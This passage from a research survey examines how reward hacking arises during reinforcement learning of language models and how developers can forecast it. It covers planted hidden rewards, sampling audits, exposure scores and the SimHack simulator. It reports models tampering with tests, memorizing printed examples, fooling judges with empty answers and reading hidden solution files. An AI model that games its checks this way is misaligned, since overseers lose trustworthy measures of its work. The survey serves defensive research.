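A single update makes an exploit only slightly more likely, and updates from batches without the exploit can make it less likely again. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes a rare behavior needs. They trained small models from scratch on text puzzles in which a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, usually works but is occasionally broken for good. The rare behavior was switching to another tool after two or three failures, which is a legitimate skill, not an exploit.

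Over 400 runs, the models that would learn to switch tools could be predicted by calculating, before each run, how many groups of attempts were expected to include at least one that switched and won. When this number was about 10, models learned to switch in one run in ten. When it was 35, they learned to in half the runs, and when it was 80, in nine out of ten.

When switching was too rare for any run to learn it, training made it even rarer. The familiar tool kept earning rewards, and the models' small initial probability of switching fell by between a quarter and a half. A model could lose a rare exploit in the same way if honest outputs keep earning rewards while the exploit goes unsampled.

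Near the threshold, runs usually learned to switch for either all nine kinds of obstacle or none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some. With four to eight times the usual training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before, almost exactly as many as the calculation predicted.

At their initial rates, "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" would have appeared in about 20, 40 and 60 outputs over Prime Intellect's 100 steps. In that range, chance decided the outcome of many of the puzzle runs. The comparison is only suggestive, because the threshold of 35 depends on the puzzle and the training recipe. Lowering the learning rate or using a simpler optimizer made the threshold two to three times higher.

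Even the effect of group size is unsettled. With the total number of attempts fixed, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that 9 of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. Using larger groups left fewer of them, and a second success in the same group added little. However, Deng and colleagues, who studied actual reward hacking in programming, found that more rollouts per prompt could make the hacking start earlier.

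### How task difficulty changes the takeover

An exploit also competes with honest ways of earning reward. Suppose the hidden reward has a weight of 0.2 and the visible task has a weight of 0.8. An output that contains the planted word but scores only 0.6 on the task earns 0.68. An output without the word that scores 0.9 on the task earns 0.72, so training favors the honest output. If every output scores 0.6 on the task, those with the word earn 0.68 and those without it earn 0.48, so training favors the exploit.

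Prime Intellect varied this competition by changing how the visible reward counted the checks on the output, while keeping the prompt the same. The planted word in these runs was "silver".

| How outputs earned the visible reward | Visible reward during training | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the easiest check, the only one active | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
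| Pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word took over sooner when the visible reward was out of reach or already at its maximum than when the model could still improve at the visible task. In the two faster cases, the visible reward hardly differed between rollouts, so the hidden reward supplied most of the learning signal.

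The evidence for this pattern is modest. Repeated runs of one recipe can differ by more than 11 steps, so the gap between 47 and 58 could be chance, though the gap between 38 and 77 is harder to attribute to chance. Room for improvement also doesn't fully explain the timing. The visible reward rose more with all the checks averaged than with seven, yet "silver" came to dominate 19 steps sooner.

In another run, Prime Intellect added a rule against using the letter "v", and this encouraged the word "silver" even though it contains a "v". Many ordinary words also contain a "v", so the rule made a high visible reward harder to reach, and the hidden reward was then easier to improve.

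Instructions had a similar effect. When the prompt told the model not to write about metals, "silver" took over at step 41, compared with step 64 without the instruction. In a 3-billion-parameter model, it took over at step 53 with the instruction and step 66 without it. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made related words more likely, even though the instruction was to avoid them.

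### Exploits that replace honest work

The planted word earned a bonus on top of the visible reward, but many real exploits don't. A program that tampers with its tests earns the same reward as one that passes them legitimately. GRPO then reinforces the exploit more strongly when fewer of the other rollouts pass. In a group of 16, one successful exploit gets an advantage of 3.9 if all the others fail, about 0.9 if eight others pass legitimately, and zero if all the others pass.

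This suggests that only half of Prime Intellect's finding about difficulty applies to exploits of this kind. Hard problems should still favor hacking because few honest programs compete with it, but problems the model always solves should not, since tampering with the tests earns nothing extra.

An exploit can still displace correct answers that earn the same reward, because one set of parameters produces both. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives how the odds of hacks against correct answers change in an idealized version of training without sampling noise:

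$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{P_H}{P_G}=a(1-a)\left[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\right]$$

$P_H$ and $P_G$ are the probabilities of hacks and correct answers, $a$ is the share of all outputs that the checker accepts, and $q$ is the share of accepted outputs that are hacks. The arrows $s_H$, $s_G$ and $s_N$ are the directions in which to change the model's parameters to make hacks, correct answers and rejected answers more likely.

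The last term in the brackets is never negative, and if the arrows stay fixed, it grows as hacks become more common. Hacking can therefore speed up its own growth. While hacks are rare, $q$ is close to zero, so the other term determines whether hacks gain on correct answers. They do if the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct answers. Otherwise hacks lose ground to correct answers, even though the checker rewards them fully.

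Difficulty may also make a model more likely to try an exploit in the first place. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five finished models on three puzzle games at five levels of difficulty, and the hack rate rose with difficulty for most models and games. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), harder versions of the tasks raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's exploit rate from 0% to 1.8% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0% to 1.2%, although the available exploits were the same.

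Neither study trained the models on these tasks, so they measure only the starting rate, not its growth. The starting rate still matters, because at 1.8% a batch of 128 rollouts would contain about two exploits, as many as in the batches where "midnight" took over on schedule.

Task order can also matter. Deng and colleagues found that putting easy problems first made hacking start earlier, possibly because this concentrated the hard problems, for which correct programs are rare, later in training.

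### Which exploit will the model find?

Prime Intellect knew which word to count, but a developer preparing a real training run has to consider exploits that nobody has listed. These can be likely as a group even when each one is very rare. Suppose a task allows 1,000 different exploits, each with a probability of one in 100,000 per rollout. A batch of 128 rollouts has a 72% chance of containing at least one exploit, but any particular exploit would take about 780 steps to appear on average. The developer could be confident that the model would soon find an exploit, but couldn't predict which one.

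Early samples can reveal little about later exploits. In EleutherAI's follow-up study of supervised training, roughly 10,000 attempts at the first checkpoint produced only two exploits, each of a different type. Some types absent from that sample later became common.

Theories also differ on which exploit dominates when a policy has several that earn the same reward. In Rad and colleagues' model, the exploit that was most common at the start eventually dominates. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar find that GRPO leaves the ratios between equally rewarded outputs unchanged on average, so random differences between batches can decide which one dominates. Ranking exploits by their initial rate would therefore predict the outcome well under the first theory but poorly under the second.

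An exploit can also spread to prompts where the model has never tried it. In one of the puzzle runs, the model never switched tools on one kind of obstacle during training, so a developer checking only that prompt would have seen no switches to count. Its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned to switch on the other kinds.

Forecasting is much easier once several copies of an exploit appear in every batch, because a developer can then measure how fast its odds are growing and extrapolate. But this leaves little time, since at the growth rate fitted to "forgotten", an exploit goes from two copies in a batch of 128 to half of all rollouts in about 18 steps. Most of the uncertainty about the onset comes from the period before an exploit appears this often, when the timing depends on chance and on exploits the developer may not know to look for.

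## Can sampling before training show how exploitable an environment is?

Developers can look for exploits before training by sampling the initial policy in the training environment, which consists of the tasks and the evaluator that scores them. Sampling doesn't update the policy, so any exploits that turn up do no harm, and developers can still fix the evaluator or drop the affected tasks.

### How a sampling audit works

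The developer samples many outputs for each task, using the same prompts and settings that training will use. The proxy scores every output, and a stricter check scores those that pass. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) points out that a stricter check, such as a full test suite, usually exists but costs too much to run on every rollout. An audit runs it on far fewer outputs.

Suppose a developer samples 64 outputs for each of 200 programming tasks and, for illustration, runs both checks on all of them.

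| | Stricter check passes | Stricter check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy passes | 5,100 | 60 |
| Proxy fails | 40 | 7,600 |

The 60 outputs at the top right are the ones that matter, because training would reinforce all of them, including any that are genuine attempts with a bug the proxy misses. The 40 correct outputs that the proxy rejects slow down learning, but the policy can't exploit them.

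The two checks agree on 99.2% of outputs, but the disagreements may be concentrated in a few tasks. If 48 of the 60 disagreements come from two tasks that the policy never solves honestly, then the policy already exploits the proxy in 37.5% of its attempts at those tasks, and only those exploits earn a reward. A developer should therefore look at the counts for each task as well as the average. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* found something similar during training. In one programming environment, starting with the prompts that had the fewest passing rollouts halved the number of strict checks needed to suppress hacking.

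The agreement rate can still help in choosing between evaluators. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often candidate judges agreed with their panel of stronger models on answers to 2,000 medical and science prompts. The weakest judge agreed 76% to 82% of the time and the strongest 92%. Policies then trained against the strongest judge hacked less than those trained against the weakest, but they still hacked. The panel rejected between 15% and 28% of the criteria that the strongest judge newly credited, with no upward trend. The agreement rate had ranked the two judges correctly, although the weakest and strongest candidates are the easiest pair to rank.

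The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured how far seven deliberately damaged verifiers were from the truth, then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each. Policies hacked two differently built verifiers that were too optimistic. Rewards based only on the final outcome failed differently. They reached their maximum within a few steps, after which the policy learned almost nothing from them.

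### What best-of-*n* adds

Ordinary samples show what the policy does when nothing pushes it toward high proxy reward. Best-of-*n* adds some of that push, and a developer can calculate its effect from outputs already sampled. If $m$ outputs for a task are in order from lowest to highest proxy reward, without ties, the $i$-th is the best of $n$ randomly chosen ones with probability

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{m}{n}.$$

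Averaging the stricter scores with these weights gives the true reward for every $n$ up to $m$.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) used curves of this kind to audit reward models. At $n=64$, about half of the selected outputs come from the top 1% by proxy reward, so a reward model can do well on average and still fail under selection. In one test, the reward model was given only the answer, without the question. The share of selected answers that were correct peaked at $n=4$ and had fallen by 6 percentage points by $n=256$. When the reward model was also given the question, they found no reliable fall. On public data covering several subjects and reward models, falls were rare and occurred only in code generation. However, those data had only 32 responses per prompt, and the paper proves that no finite set of samples can rule out a fall at larger $n$.

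When the proxy is a pass or fail, best-of-*n* amounts to choosing at random among the outputs that pass. If honest solutions have probability $g$ and exploits have probability $h$, it selects an exploit with probability

$$\frac{h}{g+h}\left[1-(1-g-h)^n\right].$$

The table applies this to three tasks with the same initial exploit rate.

| Task | Honest success | Exploit rate | Exploit selected, *n* = 64 | Exploit selected, *n* = 1,024 |
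|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 40% | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Very hard | 0.1% | 0.1% | 6% | 44% |
| Impossible to solve honestly | 0% | 0.1% | 6% | 64% |

Like training, best-of-*n* thus favors exploits most where honest success is rare. But it can never select exploits more often than $h/(g+h)$, their share among passing outputs. Training can exceed this share because each update changes the policy, and it can also spread an exploit from one task to another. A low exploit rate under best-of-*n* is therefore weaker evidence about what training will do than a high one is.

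### What published audits have found

Most published audits of training environments and benchmarks use a strong model that deliberately looks for exploits. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write wrong solutions designed to pass the existing tests. It succeeded on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and on 4 of 16 usable tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of programming tasks. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals for these success rates are wide, at about 18% to 42% for SWE-bench Verified and 10% to 50% for R2E-Gym. The SWE-bench tasks also came from only 2 of the benchmark's 12 projects.

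The result also depends on how hard the attacker tries. One round of attempts broke 9 of the 49 SWE-bench tasks, and two more rounds that used feedback from the failures broke another 5. Stopping after the first round would have missed about a third of those 14 tasks, and a stronger attacker might have broken more.

Rajan then checked whether models benefit from the weak tests in practice. Among tasks of similar difficulty, 134 submitted systems solved the exploitable ones 14 percentage points more often than the others. The paper's confidence interval, about 12 to 16 points, is too narrow, because every system was tested on the same 49 tasks. For one system, the difference in solve rate between 14 tasks and the other 35 has a standard error of up to 16 points, and adding systems doesn't average out the luck of which tasks were sampled.

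The largest audit covered tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told models to look for ways to pass 1,860 of these tasks without doing the work. In over 40,000 trials, they found 395 candidates and confirmed 331 as exploitable, or 18% of all the tasks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports 409 exploitable tasks, or 22%, also out of 1,860. Both papers report 3,632 hacks in total, so they probably draw on the same trials but count exploitable tasks differently. Their results differ much more for the benchmark Terminal Bench 2.0, where one paper reports 14 of 89 tasks as exploitable and the other reports 47. A percentage from such an audit is hard to interpret without knowing the rule for counting a task as exploitable.

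Tasks that passed the audit may still be exploitable. The audit averaged about 21 trials per task, and a task with no hacks in 21 attempts could have a hack rate of 13% with the same prompt.

These audits measure what an environment allows a determined attacker to do, but a forecast also depends on what the initial policy tends to do. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* plants exploits in text games and detects their use automatically. When the games had a hidden file containing the solution, Grok 4.1 Fast read that file in 56% of its three-game sessions and GPT-5.4 in none. However, GPT-5.4 exploited a planted programming error in 28% of sessions. A hack rate measured on one model or one kind of exploit is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another.

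In longer sessions, models often played several games before their first hack, but once they had hacked, they almost always did so again. An audit that gives the policy one short attempt can miss these exploits. If training will use long tasks with many actions, the audit should too.

The stricter check may also be wrong. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to close the gaps, 65 of 105 usable tests rejected the known correct solution. A model acting as judge had approved many of these tests without running them. A developer who used them as the stricter check would have counted correct programs as exploits.

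### Combining what the policy does with what the evaluator accepts

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* tests whether an audit can predict which exploit a policy will use first. The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, answered mathematics problems, and a language-model judge compared each answer with the correct one. The judges sometimes accepted answers with no mathematical content, such as stray symbols or a bare claim to be right. The researchers sorted these into 14 patterns and calculated each pattern's exposure:

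$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of rollouts per step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the initial policy's outputs that show the pattern, and FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. With 256 rollouts, a pattern that appears in 2% of outputs and that the judge accepts on 60% of problems has an exposure of 3.1. If the pattern appears in 0.5% of outputs and the judge accepts it on 90% of problems, exposure is 1.2.

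The unmodified policy produced the patterns only 19 times in 174,760 outputs, so the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of the patterns, varying the proportions between runs. They estimated the resulting rates from 4,000 outputs, about 5% of the number in a full run. They defined the onset as the point where a pattern's share of successful exploits had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

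Twelve of the 36 main runs reached an onset, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure reached it first. The judge's false-positive rate alone would have identified that pattern in 6 of those runs, and the policy's own rate alone in 2. The judge's general accuracy was a misleading predictor, because runs with more accurate judges had somewhat more exploitation.

Six further runs tested the formula directly, with only two patterns in each. In four of them, the pattern that the policy wrote 3.6 to 5.6 times as often won, even though the judge accepted the other more often. In the other two, the pattern that the judge accepted three times as often won, even though the policy wrote the other slightly more often. The researchers had recorded all six predictions before training. In four more runs, they made the judge reject one pattern, to imitate a repair, and correctly predicted the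 first exploit in three.

Exposure leaves out how much each reward is worth. No pattern reached an onset on easy problems, even with an exposure as high as 9.4, because honest answers there earned most of the reward. The researchers therefore tried a second score that estimates a pattern's average advantage under GRPO:

$$\hat{p}\,\frac{\text{FPR}-q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

where $q_0$ is the share of the initial policy's outputs that the judge accepts. The score is negative if the judge accepts a pattern less often than the policy's average output, so training should suppress such a pattern. This explains the one wrong prediction after a repair. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and the policy's average output 26% of the time, so using the pattern brought almost no advantage.

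The forecast covers only the first exploit. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the second pattern reached onset 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. Once most rollouts used the first pattern, whichever pattern fooled the judge more often had the advantage. If a developer repairs only the top-ranked flaw, the policy may exploit the next one instead.

Across these runs, the time to onset was also roughly inversely proportional to exposure. But all of the runs used one small policy and nearly the same recipe, and Deng and colleagues found that the initial hack rate does not determine the onset when recipes differ. The researchers also had to plant the patterns, so the study does not show that an audit would have found them in an ordinary policy.

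### How much does a clean audit rule out?

The upper limit for clean runs also applies to sampled outputs, as long as they are independent. If all $N$ are clean, a developer can be 95% confident that the exploit rate is below about $3/N$, which is 0.03% for 10,000 outputs.

A training run can still contain many exploits at such a rate. A run of 100 steps with 256 rollouts each samples 25,600 outputs.

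| Clean outputs in the audit | Upper limit on the exploit rate | Exploits to expect in the run at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 77 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 7.7 |
| 77,000 | 0.0039% | 1 |
| 1,500,000 | 0.0002% | 0.05 |

The developer needs about 77,000 clean outputs, three times as many as the run will sample, before expecting fewer than one exploit during the run. An expected count of one still means a 63% chance of at least one exploit. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 1.5 million clean outputs.

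The limit applies to the average over all tasks. If the 77,000 outputs cover 500 tasks equally, each task gets 154, and an exploit that occurs in 1% of outputs on one task has a 21% chance of never appearing in that task's sample.

These figures all assume that the policy stays as it was when the developer sampled it. That assumption held reasonably well in one run of *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, where the unmodified policy's initial rate implied about 8 outputs with one of the patterns over 76,800 rollouts, and training produced 5. But in the runs that did reach an onset, training had already raised the rate, and the winning patterns earned rewards before the onset at 1.2 to 3.4 times the rate their initial exposure implied.

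A developer may not need to rule out every exploit, because a few isolated ones may never take over. In the main runs of *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92, or 0.75% of rollouts, reached an onset within 300 steps. About 400 outputs with no exploits are enough to rule out a rate that high. But the threshold differs between recipes, so a small audit is enough only if the developer already knows the threshold for their recipe. In Prime Intellect's experiments, "copper" began with about 0.4 rewarded uses per batch and still took over by step 45.

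### Extrapolating from the most vulnerable prompts

Measuring probabilities instead of counting successes is one way to learn about rarer events. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that one output for it shows an unwanted behavior. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.01% may not produce the behavior in a small test. If the highest probabilities in a small set of prompts follow a regular pattern, a forecaster can extrapolate the pattern to a larger set.

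The method converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, says that for many distributions the log of the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$ becomes a straight line at high scores:

$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

where $S(\psi)$ is that share and $a$ is negative. The highest score to expect among $n$ prompts is roughly the one that a share $1/n$ of prompts exceed. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ and converting back to a probability gives

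$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=\exp\left(-e^{-\psi_n}\right).$$

(The paper prints the first formula with $-b$ instead of $+b$, which doesn't follow from the line before it.) Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the small set.

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log p_n$ by the same factor. Suppose the fitted line puts the highest probability at 0.0006% among 100 prompts and at 0.012% among 1,000. Then $-\log p_n$ falls from 12 to 9, a factor of 0.75. It should fall to 6.75 among 10,000 prompts, a probability of 0.12%, and to about 5.06 among 100,000, a probability of 0.63%. The formula sets no ceiling below 100% on the probability, so it implies that a large enough set would contain a prompt that almost always produces the behavior.

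Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

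Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, which a model can calculate without generating any text. An exploit can take many forms, so a developer would have to sample repeatedly to estimate its probability. Jones and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale, with 100 to 500 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether it would exceed one half.

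The method makes forecasts for deployment, where a fixed model receives more prompts of the same kind. Before training, a developer could use it to estimate from 1,000 tasks how likely the initial policy is to exploit the most exploitable of 100,000 tasks. It cannot predict how that probability will change once training updates the policy.

### Steering the model toward rare exploits

Importance sampling is another way to reach rare events. It makes an exploit common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. EleutherAI's follow-up study did this by giving a model the opening words of reasoning written by a copy that it had fine-tuned on exploits. If $y_i$ is the opening used in attempt $i$, the estimated exploit rate over $m$ attempts at a problem is

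$$\hat{p}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

where $E_i$ is 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise, $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the original model would write that opening, and $q(y_i)$ is the probability that the copy would. An exploit counts for little if the original model would hardly ever have started that way.

The estimate is correct on average as long as the copy can produce every opening that the original model can, but it can still be far too low in almost every experiment. Suppose the original model starts to reason about cheating once in a million attempts and then succeeds half the time. In all other attempts, it reasons normally and produces an exploit by accident once in 10,000 attempts. The true exploit rate is about 0.01%, and nearly all of the exploits are accidental.

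Now suppose that the copy reasons about cheating in 10% of attempts. A thousand attempts produce about 50 deliberate exploits, each with a weight of 0.00001, giving an estimate of 0.00005%. Accidental exploits have a weight of about 1.1, but there is a 91% chance that none appears in the other 900 attempts, which leaves the estimate 200 times too low. If one does appear, the estimate is about 11 times too high.

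A similar error appeared when EleutherAI compared the estimates with rates measured by sampling eight checkpoints of GPT-OSS 20B without any added opening.

| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

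EleutherAI says the first three estimates were 2 to 5 orders of magnitude too low. (For checkpoints 6 and 25, its published ratios of estimate to measurement are about ten times smaller than its published rates imply, so some of those figures must be misprints.) The early estimates were based on one to ten successful exploits. The later ones exceed 100%, which is possible because the formula doesn't limit the weights. By the time the estimates were roughly right, ordinary sampling could already measure the rate.

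The method mainly measured how likely the model was to hack deliberately. Its early estimates were low because most early exploits were accidental, with no exploit-related reasoning before them. By checkpoint 44, the reasoning behind 160 of 192 exploits contained a word such as "cheat" or "bypass", but the first such word typically came 41% of the way through, while the copy's openings mentioned cheating at the start.

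The estimates were more useful as a trend. For each type of exploit, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the hack rate would later exceed 10%. It scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen type that later exceeded 10% has a steeper slope than one that did not, so guessing gives 0.5. Over 16 cases, 6 of which exceeded 10%, the AUC was 0.90 using checkpoints up to the second and 1.00 after adding the third. With openings from a fine-tuned model of another family, the AUC was 0.63 and 0.82, and with openings that Claude wrote on request, it was no better than chance.

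EleutherAI acknowledges that this was an easy test. All six exploit types that emerged did so in a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on other exploits of the same general style. Eight of the ten that did not emerge came from training on unrelated data, so the test mainly showed whether the slope could be used to distinguish a model that was learning to exploit from one that wasn't. Only two types failed to emerge in the exploit-trained model, which is too few to show that the method can predict which exploits will appear within a single reinforcement learning run.

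Audits that tell a model to look for flaws find exploits that the model can plan, but they can miss the accidental ones. The first exploits that training rewards may be ordinary mistakes that happen to pass. A developer can find those only by sampling the policy with its normal prompts and running the stricter check on every output that passes, even if its reasoning looks honest.

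## Can cheap reference runs forecast the onset in a run not yet started?

Records of finished training runs can show how training will change the initial policy, while samples from that policy can't. SimHack, a simulator that Deng and colleagues published in October 2026, learns from cheap runs how each update changes a model's tendency to hack. It then simulates a more expensive run that has not started.

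### Why the initial hack rate is not enough

When only the exploit varies, as with Prime Intellect's planted words, its initial rate helps predict when it will take over. This did not hold when Deng and colleagues compared different policies and recipes. One policy hacked more often than another before training but took longer to reach the onset, which they defined as hacking in half of all rollouts.

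Changing the order of the prompts, the number of rollouts per prompt or the learning rate could substantially shift when the same initial policy reaches the onset. For Qwen3-4B, a learning rate less than half the usual one seems to have kept hacking from becoming dominant. An audit of the initial policy would give the same hack rate for all of these recipes, so a developer couldn't use it to choose between them.

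### The training runs

The policies wrote programs for exercises from LeetCode, a programming practice website. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing either a full set of tests or a weaker check that the model could exploit. In one environment, with 992 problems, the model could tamper with the weaker check. In the other, with 950 problems, the check used only the examples printed in the prompt, so the model could memorize their answers.

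Deng and colleagues labeled every rollout as correct, hacking or other. They counted a program as a memorization hack only if it passed every printed example and none of the remaining tests. They labeled a partly correct program that passed the examples "other".

The study includes 325 runs covering 33 recipes and two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The runs contain over 19 million rollouts and took about 9,000 A100 GPU-hours. Only 20 runs used the memorization environment, so most of the evidence concerns test tampering.

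### How the simulator works

SimHack doesn't simulate the model's parameters or write any text. For each prompt, it keeps only the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, hacking or other. Samples from the real initial policy provide the starting values. The simulator then repeats three steps:

1. It selects the prompts that the planned recipe would use next.
2. For each of these prompts, it draws as many outcomes as the recipe has rollouts, using the current probabilities.
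3. It updates the probabilities for every prompt, including those outside the batch.

For the third step, SimHack uses log-odds, here the logarithm of the probability of a correct or hacking outcome divided by the probability of an "other" outcome. It records how far training has moved each of these from its initial value. If $\Delta_t$ is that offset at step $t$, the update without its smoothing term is

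$$\Delta_{t+1}=\Delta_t+\rho_t\,(A_t\Delta_t+b_t)$$

where $\rho_t$ depends on the learning rate. The multiplicative effect $A_t$ strengthens or weakens changes that training has already made. The additive effect $b_t$ can start a change from nothing. All offsets are zero before training, so only additive effects matter in the first update.

Both effects depend on the simulated outcomes, which SimHack weights by their advantages, as GRPO does.

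Any of the 992 prompts can affect any other, and correct and hacking outcomes can have different effects. Learning each effect separately would require nearly four million numbers for $A$ and as many again for $b$. SimHack instead learns, for each prompt and behavior, short lists of numbers that describe how strongly it influences others and how strongly others influence it. It calculates each effect by combining these lists, so it has far fewer numbers to learn.

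The simulator learns these lists by predicting the outcomes at each step of the reference runs. During fitting, it updates its probabilities using the real rollouts, but in a forecast it has to use its own simulated rollouts, so early errors can build up.

The approach builds on *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023), which simulated how a language model's loss on a test example changes during ordinary fine-tuning. After each batch, the simulator multiplies the loss by one learned number and adds another. If two training examples each halve the loss, it falls from 100 to 50 and then to 25, so whichever example comes second reduces the loss by less. A simulator with only additive effects could not represent this.

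Guu and colleagues could give their simulator the exact training examples in advance. In reinforcement learning the policy generates its own training data, so SimHack has to draw the outcomes at random. Repeating the simulation therefore gives a distribution of onset times instead of a single prediction.

### One update with made-up numbers

Suppose a batch contains only prompt A, with 16 rollouts. Three are correct, one is a hack, and the other 12 compile but fail both checks. The hack and the three correct programs each get 3.5 points and the failures get 0.5, so each of those four has an advantage of 1.73. SimHack averages over the 16 rollouts, which gives the hack a signal of 1.73/16 = 0.108 and the three correct programs a combined signal of 0.325.

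The table shows how these signals affect hacking on prompt B, which is not in the batch. The learned effects are invented.

| Outcome on A | Signal | Additive effect on B | Multiplicative effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hack | 0.108 | 0.108 × 2 = 0.22 | 0.108 × 1.1 = 0.12 |
| Three correct programs | 0.325 | 0.325 × (−0.2) = −0.07 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.15 | 0.12 |

If earlier training has raised B's hacking log-odds by 1.0 and we take $\rho_t$ as 1, the new offset is 1.0 + 0.12 × 1.0 + 0.15 = 1.27. Suppose B's offset for correct programs also rises, from 0.50 to 0.55.

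| Outcome on B | Initial policy | Before this update | After this update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 28.7% | 29.6% |
| Hacking | 1% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Other | 79% | 68.9% | 67.4% |

A single hack on A has raised the hack rate on B by about a quarter, although the model did not attempt B in this step. When the simulator reaches B, it is more likely to draw a hack, and that hack can raise the rate on other prompts.

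### How accurate were the forecasts?

For their main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all using the same recipe. They then forecast runs of the 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes in the test-tampering environment, simulating each recipe 100 times.

The baseline is the forecast from five real runs of the same recipe, averaged over 100 random splits of the ten they had.

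| Target recipe | Error of SimHack | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Prompts with most initial hacking first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Prompts with most initial hacking last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
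| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The zero errors in the first row probably mean that neither the real runs nor the simulated ones reached the onset, so the scoring assigned the same final step to all of them. If so, SimHack correctly forecast no onset, but the zero doesn't measure how precisely it can time one. Excluding this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs.

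SimHack also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67 for five real runs. This advantage is uncertain because there were only eight recipes. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.85 correlation is about 0.35 to 0.97, by a standard approximation.

SimHack's advantage over the real runs nearly disappeared for early onsets, which matter more to a developer who wants to stop before hacking begins. The loss for the 20th percentile averaged 7.9% for SimHack and 8.3% for five real runs. With 32 rollouts per prompt, SimHack's loss was 14.4%, compared with 3.8% for the real runs. Because the loss penalizes late forecasts more heavily, 14.4% corresponds to a forecast 18% too late or 72% too early.

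### How can a simulation beat real runs?

Even five real runs of the target recipe give a noisy estimate of its median onset. Suppose onsets follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 steps and a standard deviation of 40. The median of five runs then misses the true median by 17 steps on average, and the medians of two separate groups of five differ by an average of 24 steps, or 24% of the mean. That difference is close to the 23.5% error that Deng and colleagues measured.

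The median of 100 simulated runs has much less random error. If the simulator reproduced this distribution exactly, its median would differ from the true median by only about 4 steps. Even if the simulator always placed the onset 10 steps too late, its forecast would differ from the median of five held-out runs by about 19 steps on average, less than 24.

SimHack also uses more information from each run than the comparison forecast, which uses only the onset step of each real run. SimHack can learn how hacking spreads from the outcomes of several hundred thousand rollouts in the ten reference runs.

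The result may still be partly luck. In the example, even a forecast of exactly 100 steps would differ from the median of five held-out runs by an average of 17 steps, or about 17%, because those runs vary too. SimHack's error of 11.3% is lower than that, so its error on new recipes may well be larger.

### What does a forecast cost?

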